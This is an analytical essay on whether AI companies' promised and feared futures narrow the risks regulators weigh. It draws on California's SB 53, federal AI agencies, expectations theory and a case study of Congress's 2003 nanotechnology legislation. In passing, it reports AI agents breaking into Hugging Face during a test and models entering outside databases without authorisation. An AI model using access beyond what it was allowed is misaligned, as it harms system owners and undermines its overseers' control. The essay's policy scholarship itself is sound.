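# How company-promoted visions of AI futures shape which risks regulators consider

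## What it means for a company's vision to shape a regulator's view of risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. The largest of these developers must assess "catastrophic risk", which the statute limits to deaths, serious injuries and property losses from a single large incident (archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This definition covers a model that gives someone expert help in making a biological weapon, but not one that marks down job applicants because of their race, however many applicants lose out.

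State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, knew about the harm it leaves out. In the interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, a journalist asked him why the law concentrates on the worst imaginable harms. Wiener replied that the risks of AI are varied, and began his list with algorithmic discrimination and job loss. The omission was therefore a choice, and the AI industry may influence such choices. AI companies publish both hopeful and alarming accounts of the future their technology will bring, and the people who write rules read them. The legislative findings at the head of SB 53 even cite the safety frameworks that major developers had already published voluntarily. Companies' accounts of the future may narrow the range of futures and risks that public authorities prepare for, or they may alert authorities to dangers they would otherwise have missed.

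### The main terms

A corporate vision is a company's public account of the future its technology will bring, whether a promise or a warning. Visions contain expectations, which are public claims about what a technology will do. Other people act on these claims before anyone can test them. For example, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has set the expectation of "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) quotes him while arguing that governments know too little about the AI systems companies use in-house. The paper criticizes company secrecy, but it still relies on a company's forecast to show why the problem is urgent.

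An official future is the one future that an organisation's plans take for granted, often without anybody writing it down. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These thresholds reflect a picture in which danger comes from the biggest training runs at the richest companies. That picture may become outdated. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the scientific review that grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, points out that developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a training threshold does not measure. The state's legislators evidently had doubts too, since they included a finding that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future and required a yearly review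 of the definitions.

Legislators respond to events as well as to companies' accounts of AI's future. A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that puts a risk on the policy agenda. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. By late August, Kelley (2026) had reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a major federal AI bill to include wording on containing models. Anyone who credits a rule to a company's essay has to rule out the possibility that an event like this explains it.

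### How a harm becomes a risk that regulators consider

Regulators, in the broad sense, are the people who write or apply public rules: legislators, agency staff and the drafters of official codes. Considering a risk in a way that affects the people exposed to it takes more than reading about it. Somebody has to define the risk in law, put it on a risk list (the harms that a law, code or company framework names and requires someone to assess), set a threshold, assign staff and money, and find a way to measure it. The order of these steps varies, and a risk can stall at any of them.

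SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by listing the dangers that count. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and must involve a model doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government. It affects whistleblowers as well as risk assessments. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the term covers only specific types of risk and only harms above a high threshold, which limits the dangers that employees can report under the law's protection.

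The threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a "single incident." An earlier draft set the number of people at more than 100, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The single-incident requirement probably matters more than either figure, because a chatbot that contributed to a hundred deaths in a hundred separate households would not meet it.

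In California, the Office of Emergency Services reads the reports. According to a summary of the state laws by the consultancy KPMG, a financial regulator does this in New York and the emergency management agency does it in Illinois. The summary also mentions a fee through which large developers pay a share of a state's costs. Emergency offices are much better suited to single, sudden disasters than to a harm that builds up over years of hiring decisions.

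The federal division that assesses new AI systems is "tiny", has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It belongs to the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In June, when the centre had an earlier name, a House committee advanced a bill to put it into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

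Measurement comes last and gets the least attention. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, but, as *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) observes, it does not specify which tests give meaningful evidence of them. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared 194,955 questions from existing benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, with the risks listed in the EU's code of practice. Questions about bias and hallucination (confident false statements) dominated, and almost none concerned loss of control. That emphasis is nearly the opposite of California's definition, which includes loss of control and leaves out bias. The study dates from August 2025 and covers only benchmarks, not the tests that developers design and run privately.

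### Why regulators depend on developers

The company that built an unreleased system holds most of what a regulator could measure about it. Once a model is on sale, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. A system that only its developer uses gets none of this outside scrutiny. Kwon and Casper explain that regulators cannot reliably establish for themselves which of these systems exist or what they can do. Legal requirements can also be circular, because an agency needs facts about a system to show that it has jurisdiction but needs jurisdiction to compel the company to disclose those facts. Bengio and colleagues add that leading companies have internal systems more capable than their public ones. The companies also know what data they used, what safety problems arose in development and how their models did on internal tests. They keep much of this private,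 sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security.

Under SB 53, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. The office does not receive the underlying data, and Kwon and Casper find no mechanism in the statute for verifying the summary. The public does not see these reports, since they are exempt from the state's public records law. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with drug companies, which must submit trial protocols before testing starts. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes fuller reports that cover an internal model's capabilities, uses, safeguards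 and governance.

Is this dependence a defect? Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defend the bargain behind SB 53. Much of the expertise is in the companies, so the state lets them design their own risk practices and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. They also report that dangers once hypothetical are now on record: models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and have entered outside databases without authorisation. People who warned of such things before the law passed, company staff among them, told legislators something true. (One of the report's thirteen writers has since moved to Anthropic and another to the Office of Emergency Services, which gives some idea of how small this pool of experts is.)

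*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the US advocacy group ARI, objects that California's SB 53 has no strong requirement for independent verification of industry claims. It quotes the expert report on which California drew for the law. That report warned that companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence is available, as tobacco companies did, and concluded that their claims need independent verification. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* puts part of the blame on governments, which outsourced their technology for decades and lost the skill to judge it. The essay recalls a 2023 hearing at which Senator John Kennedy invited OpenAI's Sam Altman to "tell us what rules to implement".

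Companies give regulators both test results and forecasts. An inspector with access could check a test result on an unreleased model, because it describes the present, but no inspector can check a forecast about 2028. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that a developer makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so an honest, reasonable forecast that turns out wrong doesn't break the rule. A regulator who has to take the company's word for the test result also has little independent basis for doubting the forecast.

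### What can narrow

Narrowing means that regulators give serious weight to fewer futures or risks. The range of remedies they think possible can shrink in a similar way. Any of these can narrow without the others, even within one document. Bengio and colleagues consider several futures, writing that between now and 2030 AI progress could slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. Yet their list of risks is shorter than the one in the 2025 edition, which also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

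Nothing in the report ties the shorter list to a company, though Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers. In his foreword, Bengio gives the reasons for the change as extensive consultation and a wish to complement other efforts, including a United Nations scientific panel. The writers had full discretion over the content, and about thirty civil society organisations also reviewed it.

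In California, remedies have shrunk while the risks covered have stayed much the same. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, concerned catastrophes similar to those in SB 53, but the California State Assembly analysis describes far heavier duties in it, including audits, a shutdown capability and a ban on releasing some models. KQED reported that even before the veto, Wiener had removed a new state oversight division and the attorney general's power to sue before a catastrophe occurred over negligent safety practices. Wiener said the amendments reflected advice from safety groups, academics, startups and developers including Anthropic, and were in large part meant to improve the bill's chances during a budget deficit. During the drafting of SB 53, the casualty threshold fell from 100 people to 50, which brought more incidents within the law. Counting only the risks covered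 would therefore show the law widening, even though the bill also lost a requirement for outside audits from 2030.

Elsewhere in the country, the remedies now look alike. California, New York and Illinois have all built their laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks in particular. In October 2026 the White House and several leading companies added a voluntary Joint Commitment, which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as a path toward self-regulation. Major developers were publishing safety frameworks before any state required them. Legislators may no longer have been able to picture anything stronger, or they may have lacked the votes to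 pass it.

### Influence, narrowing and harm

Critics of corporate visions tend not to distinguish between three claims, each of which can be true even if the next is false: that the visions influence regulators, that this influence narrows what regulators consider, and that the narrowing does harm.

Influence is the easiest to suspect, but a resemblance between documents is poor evidence of it. In October 2026, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) described a confidential draft bill in which Anthropic proposed that the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reported that the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. California had enacted the same numbers in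 SB 53 a year earlier, but a reader who compared the two documents without checking the dates might conclude that the state had copied the company. AI companies also disagree with each other, so regulators have no single industry view to absorb. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 as a formal version of what it and other developers already did, while OpenAI warned that the state might create another CEQA, the environmental law that many blame for California's housing shortage.

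When companies do influence regulators, they can also widen the range of risks regulators consider. For example, if developers' warnings helped to put loss of control into a statute, they added a risk to that range. Showing that companies narrowed the range requires establishing what regulators would otherwise have considered. This is hard because legislators have limited time, and attention to one risk may leave less for another.

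A short list of regulated risks is not in itself evidence of harm, because it can be a sensible division of labour. Ordinary discrimination law, for example, still binds an employer who uses a model to sort applicants, whatever SB 53 omits. AEI argues that required transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Oxford Political Review warns that the companies' influence over the public account of AI could produce policies that neglect privacy and other data harms. Confirming that forecast would require evidence that a neglected harm occurred and that a rule would have reduced it if regulators had been paying attention.

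### What different kinds of evidence can show

Earlier technologies are the best place to look for harm, because their outcomes are known. Nanotechnology, genomics and autonomous vehicles each arrived with large promises or fears, and researchers can compare what rule-makers planned for with what happened. Three cases are too few to establish a general pattern, though, and academic theories of how promises steer policy mainly suggest mechanisms to look for, rather than prove that they operated. Studies of company essays and government strategies can measure which futures appear in both, but not who took them from whom. Drafting histories are better evidence of influence, since successive versions of a law or code show when a risk was added and sometimes who proposed it. Lobbying records show what companies asked for and how much they spent, but rarely what a legislator believed beforehand.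 Experiments can isolate cause because researchers randomly assign who reads which story, but answering a questionnaire for an hour is very different from serving on a committee for a year. Scenario planning, in which officials test a rule against several futures, can expose a gap in the rule without showing whether a company's vision caused it.

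## Theories of how promises about technology steer rule-makers

The sociology of expectations is the study of how claims about future technologies affect what people do now. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, one of the field's earliest works, argued that promises turn into requirements, so that what a technology might do becomes what engineers, firms and governments have to achieve. A legislator who accepts such a requirement will tend to write rules for a world in which the promise comes true.

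### How a promise becomes a requirement

Van Lente traced the process in a research project at the chemical company AKZO, in the rise of membrane technology (filters that separate liquids or gases) and in the worldwide race for high-definition television. Supporters of membrane technology began by announcing that it had a great future, which they could not prove and did not yet have to. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, observe that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody has shown its practical value but investors must keep paying. Promises also give a project more time. Van Lente found that expectations at AKZO shaped the research agenda and protected the project.

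Next, the promise starts to constrain other people. Researchers who accepted funding have to deliver what was promised, and rival firms and governments have to decide whether they can risk staying out. People in the membrane field kept asking what Shell was planning and what Japan was funding, and a chemical company with no membrane programme now had to explain why it had none.

By the end, people treat one another's activity as evidence that the field is solid. Each new entrant adds to that impression, even if they all joined for fear of missing out. One person interviewed about membranes reasoned that the field must be important because someone from a university was writing its history.

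Governments also promote these visions, both as funders and as competitors of other governments. Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, read the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany and found much the same story in all of them: AI is coming whatever anyone does, so the nation must lead. The four countries wanted quite different things from AI, but their strategies left little room for deciding against it. The governments then put money behind the story, which makes the chosen path harder to leave. Joly and Le Renard (2021), in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises*, describe promises more generally as a means of making a new technology appear necessary.

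The same steps could narrow a regulator's view of risk without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer forecasts that AI systems will do the work of AI researchers by 2028, and a legislature sets up an office to watch for this. The office hires people who know how to test for automated research, and the next committee reads their reports on it. When a committee member asks about tenant screening, nobody in the office works on it.

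Predictions of when a technology will arrive may also become more definite as they pass from scientists to politicians. In Selin's *Time Matters* (2006), a study based largely on 17 interviews about nanotechnology, a director of the California Nanotechnology Initiative remarked that people in politics were more willing than scientists to say when advances would arrive. Selin adds that such claims justify decisions by pointing to possible consequences instead of past experience. Regulators usually work from past experience, in the form of accident records and complaints.

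### Claims that change their own chances

Scholars call a claim about the future performative when it changes what people do, and so helps or hinders its own fulfilment. In Nerlich's (2017) account of how a claim can help, people portray a future and others help bring it about by acting on the portrayal, for instance by investing. Bareis and Katzenbach quote a standard statement of the idea from *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), according to which expectations "guide activities, provide structure and legitimation, attract interest and foster investment".

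Warnings can be performative too, and they can prevent what they predict. If a company warns that its models could help someone make a biological weapon, and a legislature responds with strict controls, the attack may never happen. The warning will then look mistaken because people heeded it. So it is hard to judge forecasts by whether they come true. Pessimistic forecasts also find an audience easily, and Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, tries to explain why such stories about AI have done so well in the media.

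The theory has trouble accounting for the many promises that fail. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars formed in 2002 to study such promises, acknowledges that early hype is often far out of proportion to what follows. A theory built on promises that gathered support also needs to explain why others did not, and calling a promise "performative" doesn't explain its success if researchers can apply the label only afterwards.

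People also resist expectations about AI. Hautala and Ahlqvist (2022), in *Integrating futures imaginaries, expectations and anticipatory practices*, interviewed 26 people who build or apply AI in Finland and Singapore. Some went along with the enthusiasm, while others were critical and tried to educate the public. Both governments had consulted AI practitioners when they wrote their national strategies, so governments and practitioners influenced each other.

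### Imaginaries and vanguard visions

A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared and institutionally backed picture of a desirable society reached through technology. The idea comes from Jasanoff and Kim's *Containing the Atom* (2009), which compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that could escape control and had to be contained. South Korea's government pursued "atoms for development" and built nuclear power into its plans for the nation.

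An imaginary can affect which harms the law recognises. NEA (2019), a set of workshop slides from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, lists American laws and rulings that fit the picture of containment. One law limited the industry's liability for accidents, and a reorganisation contained a conflict of interest by separating the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. The slides also list a 1983 Supreme Court case about "nuclear fear", in which residents near Three Mile Island, the site of a reactor accident in 1979, argued that restarting the plant's undamaged reactor would harm their mental health. The court held that the regulator did not have to consider this harm, so the law treated radiation as a risk but not the dread of another accident.

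Jasanoff and Kim first applied the concept to nations. By 2015, Jasanoff had widened the definition to include corporations and social movements, according to *Shaping the future*, a review by Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne of 306 papers that use the concept. The reviewers warn that repeated use risks detaching it from its theoretical roots.

According to the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, one person's persuasive vision does not count as a sociotechnical imaginary until other people adopt it and start working to make it real. By this test, a chief executive's essay is not an imaginary on the day it appears. Barkett (2026) applies the term to OpenAI and Anthropic in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, a close reading of essays by the heads of both companies, but concedes that the method cannot show how audiences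 received the essays. It therefore leaves open whether legislators adopted the companies' vision.

The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner, who studied synthetic biology, uses the term "vanguard vision" for a future that a small group close to a technology puts forward and that wider society has yet to adopt. Barkett stresses that such a group claims the authority to say which futures are possible and which are desirable, and that others accept this because of the group's technical knowledge.

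The three concepts differ in scale and in who holds the belief. An expectation is a single claim, such as that an automated AI researcher will exist by March 2028. A vanguard vision is a whole future that a few people promote, and an imaginary is one that institutions already share and act on. They should leave different traces in regulation. An expectation might show up as a deadline or a threshold, and a vanguard vision might affect who is chosen to testify at hearings. An imaginary would be harder to spot, because legislators who share it see no need to argue for it. It may also survive many missed dates of the kind that can discredit an expectation.

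Visions and imaginaries can coexist with their rivals. Mager and Katzenbach (2021), in *Future imaginaries in the making and governing of digital technology*, stress that imaginaries around digital technology are multiple and contested. An official who hears several competing visions may consider more futures than before.

### Explanations that need no spell

A sceptic can explain much of this by ordinary motives. Frontier AI development needs enormous capital and, increasingly, official permission, so chief executives tell investors and officials what both will bring. MIT Technology Review's *Great Expectations* takes a fairly benign view of the practice, describing promises as indispensable to innovation and as a way to keep investment flowing when promoters calibrate them against real progress. Investors know that founders exaggerate, so they discount the claims accordingly, and officials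 can do the same.

Barkett accepts that talk of inevitability can support a company's valuation and that humanitarian language can reduce its regulatory risk, but argues that the essays also help to create the role of authorised steward of the technology and the interests that go with it. If that is right, making companies disclose more about their communications would not solve the deeper problem. The signalling account and Barkett's account predict the same essays, so reading the essays more closely will not show which account is right, but officials' behaviour might. If officials treat a company's forecast like a sales brochure, the range of risks they consider should not narrow much.

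Political scientists who study policy agendas mostly focus on factors other than companies' visions. John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that an issue advances when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, often briefly. Thomas Birkland later studied how disasters such as oil spills and earthquakes create these openings. In their accounts, a company's vision is at most one of the available proposals. This approach explains timing well. For example, it can account for a congressman's call for containment language within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in without a theory of imaginaries.

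Countries can draw different lessons from the same events, though. Jasanoff and Kim found that the United States and South Korea responded very differently to the same nuclear shocks, including Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Countries also differ over which past events they treat as relevant. According to *From experiments of concern to groups of concern*, a study of synthetic biology, American discussion of how to govern the field goes back to Asilomar, the 1975 meeting at which scientists drew up safety rules for their own work on recombinant DNA. British discussion goes back to the public controversy over genetically modified crops, and neither precedent came from a company's account of the future.

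The most direct challenge to the critics is that regulators may simply be learning. Developers hold most of the evidence about unreleased models, so it is sensible for an official to shift attention towards the dangers they report. Learning can also narrow the range of possibilities someone considers, as when a doctor who gets a clear test result stops considering most of the other diagnoses. This defence works only if the developer knows more about the matter in question, and knowing a model's abilities gives it no advantage in judging what happens to a rejected tenant. The developer must also have either a reason to be honest or someone checking its claims.

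The six accounts predict different things about who will name a risk first and what regulators will leave out.

| Account | Who names a risk first | What regulators leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Promise becomes requirement | The technology's promoters; officials then repeat them | Futures in which the technology disappoints, and other ways to meet the same need |
| Sociotechnical imaginary | No clear first speaker, since companies and officials share the picture | Harms that do not fit the picture, even after a shock |
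| Vanguard vision | A small expert group, before the public takes notice | Concerns of people outside the group |
| Ordinary signalling | The company, when it needs money or permission | Risks that would be costly for the company to admit, unless officials look for them elsewhere |
| Focusing events | Victims, journalists or campaigners, after a visible harm | Slow or scattered harms, and disasters without a precedent |
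| Learning from the best-informed party | The developer's staff, before outside tests confirm the risk | Harms that are easier to see from outside the company |

Four of these accounts allow the developer, or people close to it, to raise a risk first, so finding that a company named a risk before any legislator did would do little to distinguish between them. What officials do later is more informative. Suppose that developers warn of a danger, a legislature adds it to a risk list, and years of good independent tests find little sign of it. Officials who had been learning from the developers would lower its priority. The promise has become a requirement if the danger keeps its priority because an office and a budget now depend on it.

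Another clue is the range of subjects on which legislators defer to developers. A legislator who relies on developers for the results of weapons tests may be learning from the people who know most, but that would not explain why the legislator also defers to them on the future of wages or democracy.

### Measuring a fall in the number of futures

Claims about narrowing are easier to compare with a number attached. One option is the effective number of futures, which adapts a measure that ecologists use for the diversity of species. Give each future a weight equal to its share of a regulator's attention, so that the weights p add up to 1. Then calculate the entropy of the weights, which is high when attention is evenly spread, and take its exponential:

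N = exp(−Σ p ln p)

The effective number of futures is 4 when four futures get equal attention and 1 when one future gets all of it. In an invented example, an agency divides its attention among four futures with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of about 1.28 and an effective number of about 3.6. If a vivid corporate vision then shifts the weights to 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy falls to about 0.59 and the effective number to about 1.8. A simple count would show no change, because the agency's planning document still lists four scenarios.

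Researchers would have to base the weights on something such as staff hours, pages in planning documents or a survey of officials, and these sources may give different weights. The score also depends on how finely researchers divide the futures. Splitting the first agency's leading scenario into two halves of 0.2 each raises its score from 3.6 to about 4.7, although the agency's plans haven't changed. Scores are comparable only if the list of futures stays fixed.

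The measure also gives the same score to an agency that puts 0.85 of its attention on the right future and one that puts 0.85 on the wrong future. Good evidence should concentrate attention, so an agency that learns should see its score fall at some point.

Neglecting some futures is a loss only if they were likely enough, or damaging enough, to justify preparing for them. If a future has a 1 per cent chance of happening and would cause an unprepared government $100 million of avoidable damage, the expected loss is $1 million. A government that would have to spend $5 million on preparations does better to ignore it. If the avoidable damage were $10 billion, the expected loss would be $100 million, and ignoring it would be a serious mistake. Trying to consider every future can also draw concern away from present problems, as the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued in his criticism of speculative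 ethics.

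## Nanotechnology: a feared future dropped from the law

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the word. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described "assemblers", microscopic machines that would build almost anything by placing molecules one at a time. This idea, called molecular manufacturing, inspired both the greatest hopes and the worst fears about nanotechnology. In 2003 the United States Congress came close to ordering a study of whether molecular manufacturing could work.

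### One machine, two futures

A single assembler could handle only a tiny amount of material, so Drexler proposed that assemblers should build more assemblers. But, as the science writer Philip Ball explains, their number would keep doubling, and the carbon they need could come from sugar, wood or people. If a machine weighed as much as a bacterium, about a trillionth of a gram, its descendants after 100 doublings would weigh about a million billion kilograms, roughly the dry weight of all life on Earth. This assumes the machines never run short of energy or raw material. Writers called such a mass of machines "grey goo".

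The fear reached a wide public in 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that self-replicating machines could get out of control and that researchers should give up some lines of work. That year the US government launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates research across federal agencies. Federal funding rose from $116 million in 1997 to $270 million in 2000 and $960 million in 2004 (Fisher and Mahajan 2006, *Contradictory intent?*). The initiative's brochure promised "unprecedented control over the material world", and the National Science Foundation (NSF) forecast an economic impact of more than $1 trillion by 2015. McCray (2005), in *Will Small be Beautiful?*, examines how advocates used such optimism to sell the initiative, and asks why utopian visions of technology keep flourishing even though they tend to disappoint.

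Nanotechnology's promoters wanted its promised benefits without the self-replicating machines. According to Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late?*, critics commonly replied to Joy that self-replicating nanobots were impossible, or that nobody could stop the research anyway. Mihail Roco, who directed the initiative, and Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, were both known for their hostility to Drexler's ideas. Bennett and Sarewitz suspect that Joy's logic bothered such critics more than the chemistry did. In their account, the possibility of runaway replication would have made a strong case for stopping some research, and scientists found that so unthinkable that they concluded replication had to be impossible. This is speculation and hard to test, because a chemist who sincerely thought assemblers impossible would have written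 the same things.

The sociologist Arie Rip noticed a similar pattern in how people talked about the whole field. Van Lente, Coenen and colleagues, in *Expansions of Nanotechnology*, call it a dual repertoire. People attach the word "nano" to a very wide range of research and present it as revolutionary when they make promises, but treat the same technologies as nothing very new when they discuss risks. An official who believes both claims has a reason to fund the field generously but none to write new rules for it.

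The meaning of "nanotechnology" was also shifting. In *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007), Selin argues that claims about the future help to define what counts as nanotechnology, and that people have actively drawn the term towards the present. Once it mainly meant sunscreen and stain-resistant trousers, self-replicating machines could seem to fall outside the field. But in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (2011), Jones, a physicist who worked in the field, rejects the simple story that cautious scientists took over the visionaries' word to get money. He describes a bargain among many older disciplines, in which those that already had products lent credibility to those that had only promises, and gained some glamour in return.

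Little of the money went on studying what nanotechnology might do to society. Bennett and Sarewitz put the NSF's spending on such research over the initiative's first four years at about $10 million, under 0.4 per cent of the initiative's total of about $2.7 billion. The Human Genome Project's equivalent, its ELSI research, got 5 per cent by law. But the nanotechnology figure compares one agency's social research with all agencies' total spending. That research was about 1.3 per cent of the NSF's own $750 million.

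### How the study changed

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* would have required the National Academy of Sciences to study "molecular manufacturing" by name. Reviewers would have had to identify the main barriers, seek a consensus on whether it was feasible and, if it was, estimate when it might arrive on a commercial scale and recommend a research agenda. The House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19 on 7 May 2003, according to the National Institutes of Health's tracking page, *H.R. 766—Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*.

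President George W. Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, a Senate bill, on 3 December 2003. In it, Congress ordered a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was possible. In this process, molecules arrange themselves without anyone placing them, as water molecules do when they freeze into ice crystals. Manufacturers already relied on it every day.

| Provision | House bill as reported, May 2003 | Act, December 2003 |
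|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study | "Molecular manufacturing" | "Molecular self-assembly" |
| Questions for the reviewers | Current technology, barriers, relevant research, feasibility; if feasible, a date and a research agenda | Feasibility only |
| Safety study | "Safe nanotechnology", within six years | "Responsible development", due by June 2005 |
| Self-replicating machines and their release into nature | In the safety study | In the safety study |
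| Spread of molecular manufacturing | In the safety study | Omitted |

Congress therefore still required reviewers to consider safeguards against the feared self-replicating machines, and even brought the deadline forward by about four years. But it no longer asked them to investigate whether molecular manufacturing, the technology behind those machines, was possible.

Some readers thought the new wording was a mistake. Tim Harper and Paul Holister of the consultancy Cientifica wrote that nobody with a basic understanding of nanotechnology could have checked that part of the bill. The blogger Howard Lovy disagreed in *Nano's got a brand-new bag* (2003), arguing that people who understood the subject had chosen the words carefully. A week later, Harper and Holister came to agree. In a newsletter quoted in Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly deletion of MNT study from nano bill is a farce*, they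 blamed their first reading on "a combination of cynicism and naiveté".

Drexler's supporters blamed the NanoBusiness Alliance, the trade association for mainstream nanotechnology companies. In early 2004 The New Atlantis, a magazine that took Drexler's side, wrote that an Alliance official had admitted to a reporter that the group had approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the study removed. McCain chaired the committee responsible for the Senate bill. The magazine named neither the official nor the reporter. The Alliance's president, F. Mark Modzelewski, dismissed the supporters' story as "an elaborate fantasy" about a "devious cabal".

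The journalist James Pethokoukis put the question to Modzelewski in an article quoted in Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*. (Drexler's allies ran the institute, but the words are Modzelewski's own.) Modzelewski agreed that self-assembly was already known to be possible and said the study could look at "to what extent". He doubted that it would cover molecular manufacturing, "knowing the parties influencing the study", and added that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in Drexler's "futuristic sci-fi notions". His answer makes clear that the head of the Alliance knew what effect the new wording would have and was content with it, though it doesn't confirm the approach to McCain's staff.

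Pethokoukis guessed that a clever drafter had replaced "replication" with "assembly". The bill that the House committee reported does not support his guess, because its feasibility clause never mentioned replication, and the safety clause that did mention it remained.

The Senate's own papers also make it doubtful that anyone removed the study from the Senate bill. In its September 2003 report on the bill, the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation listed the reports the legislation would require, and a molecular manufacturing study was not among them. A July comparison of the two bills by the American Institute of Physics also mentions the study only on the House side. Most likely the Senate committee's bill never contained it, and legislators who reconciled the two versions that autumn accepted a form of the House's clause that required almost nothing. Lobbyists may have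 wanted this, but a senator who thought the original question silly might have wanted it too.

One legislator could have been enough to change the Act. Bennett and Sarewitz, who talked to the staff who drafted it, explain that science bills have low priority and usually need unanimous consent, so a single unhappy member can in theory block one. A representative used this leverage to win a requirement for public participation, despite opposition from Republican staff and the Bush administration.

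Both camps had access to Congress. Modzelewski testified for an earlier version of the legislation in 2002, according to AIP. Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, warned the House Committee on Science that failing to develop nanotechnology would "amount to unilateral disarmament", according to Fisher and Mahajan.

Legislators also kept using Drexler's language. On 20 November, the day the House passed the final text of S. 189 by voice vote, according to NIH's tracking page, Representative Michael Burgess welcomed a move to "an age of self-replication". The New Atlantis treats such speeches as evidence that Congress thought it was funding Drexler's vision. That may be true of some members, but the Senate committee's report gave more modest examples, such as stain-resistant fabric, self-cleaning windows and coatings for naval ships.

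### What the scientists made of it

The best-known argument over assemblers, between Drexler and Smalley, appeared in *Chemical & Engineering News* on 1 December 2003. Smalley had argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to fit around the atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that his machines would guide reactive molecules into position without such fingers. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler of having "scared our children".

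In *Bounding an emerging technology*, Kaplan and Radin (2011) argue that the magazine helped create the controversy. They class it among "para-scientific media", which have close ties to scientific journals but also seek other expert readers. They say such publications enlisted the two men and reduced complicated uncertainties to two irreconcilable positions, which influenced policy and research agendas. Congress had passed the final text of the Act eleven days before the issue's date, so the printed exchange cannot have influenced the Act's wording, although Smalley's earlier attacks on assemblers might have.

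A committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, carried out the feasibility study and held a workshop in February 2005. Its report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), briefly answered the question Congress had asked, finding that self-assembly was feasible for making both materials and devices. The committee also chose to address the broader question of whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision.

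The answer about self-assembly did not settle the broader question, because simple self-assembly has no way to correct mistakes. Suppose each joint between parts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty. A structure with 1,000 joints would be perfect about 37 per cent of the time, but one with 10,000 joints would be perfect only about once in 22,000 attempts. A factory for complex products must therefore sort, check or guide its parts.

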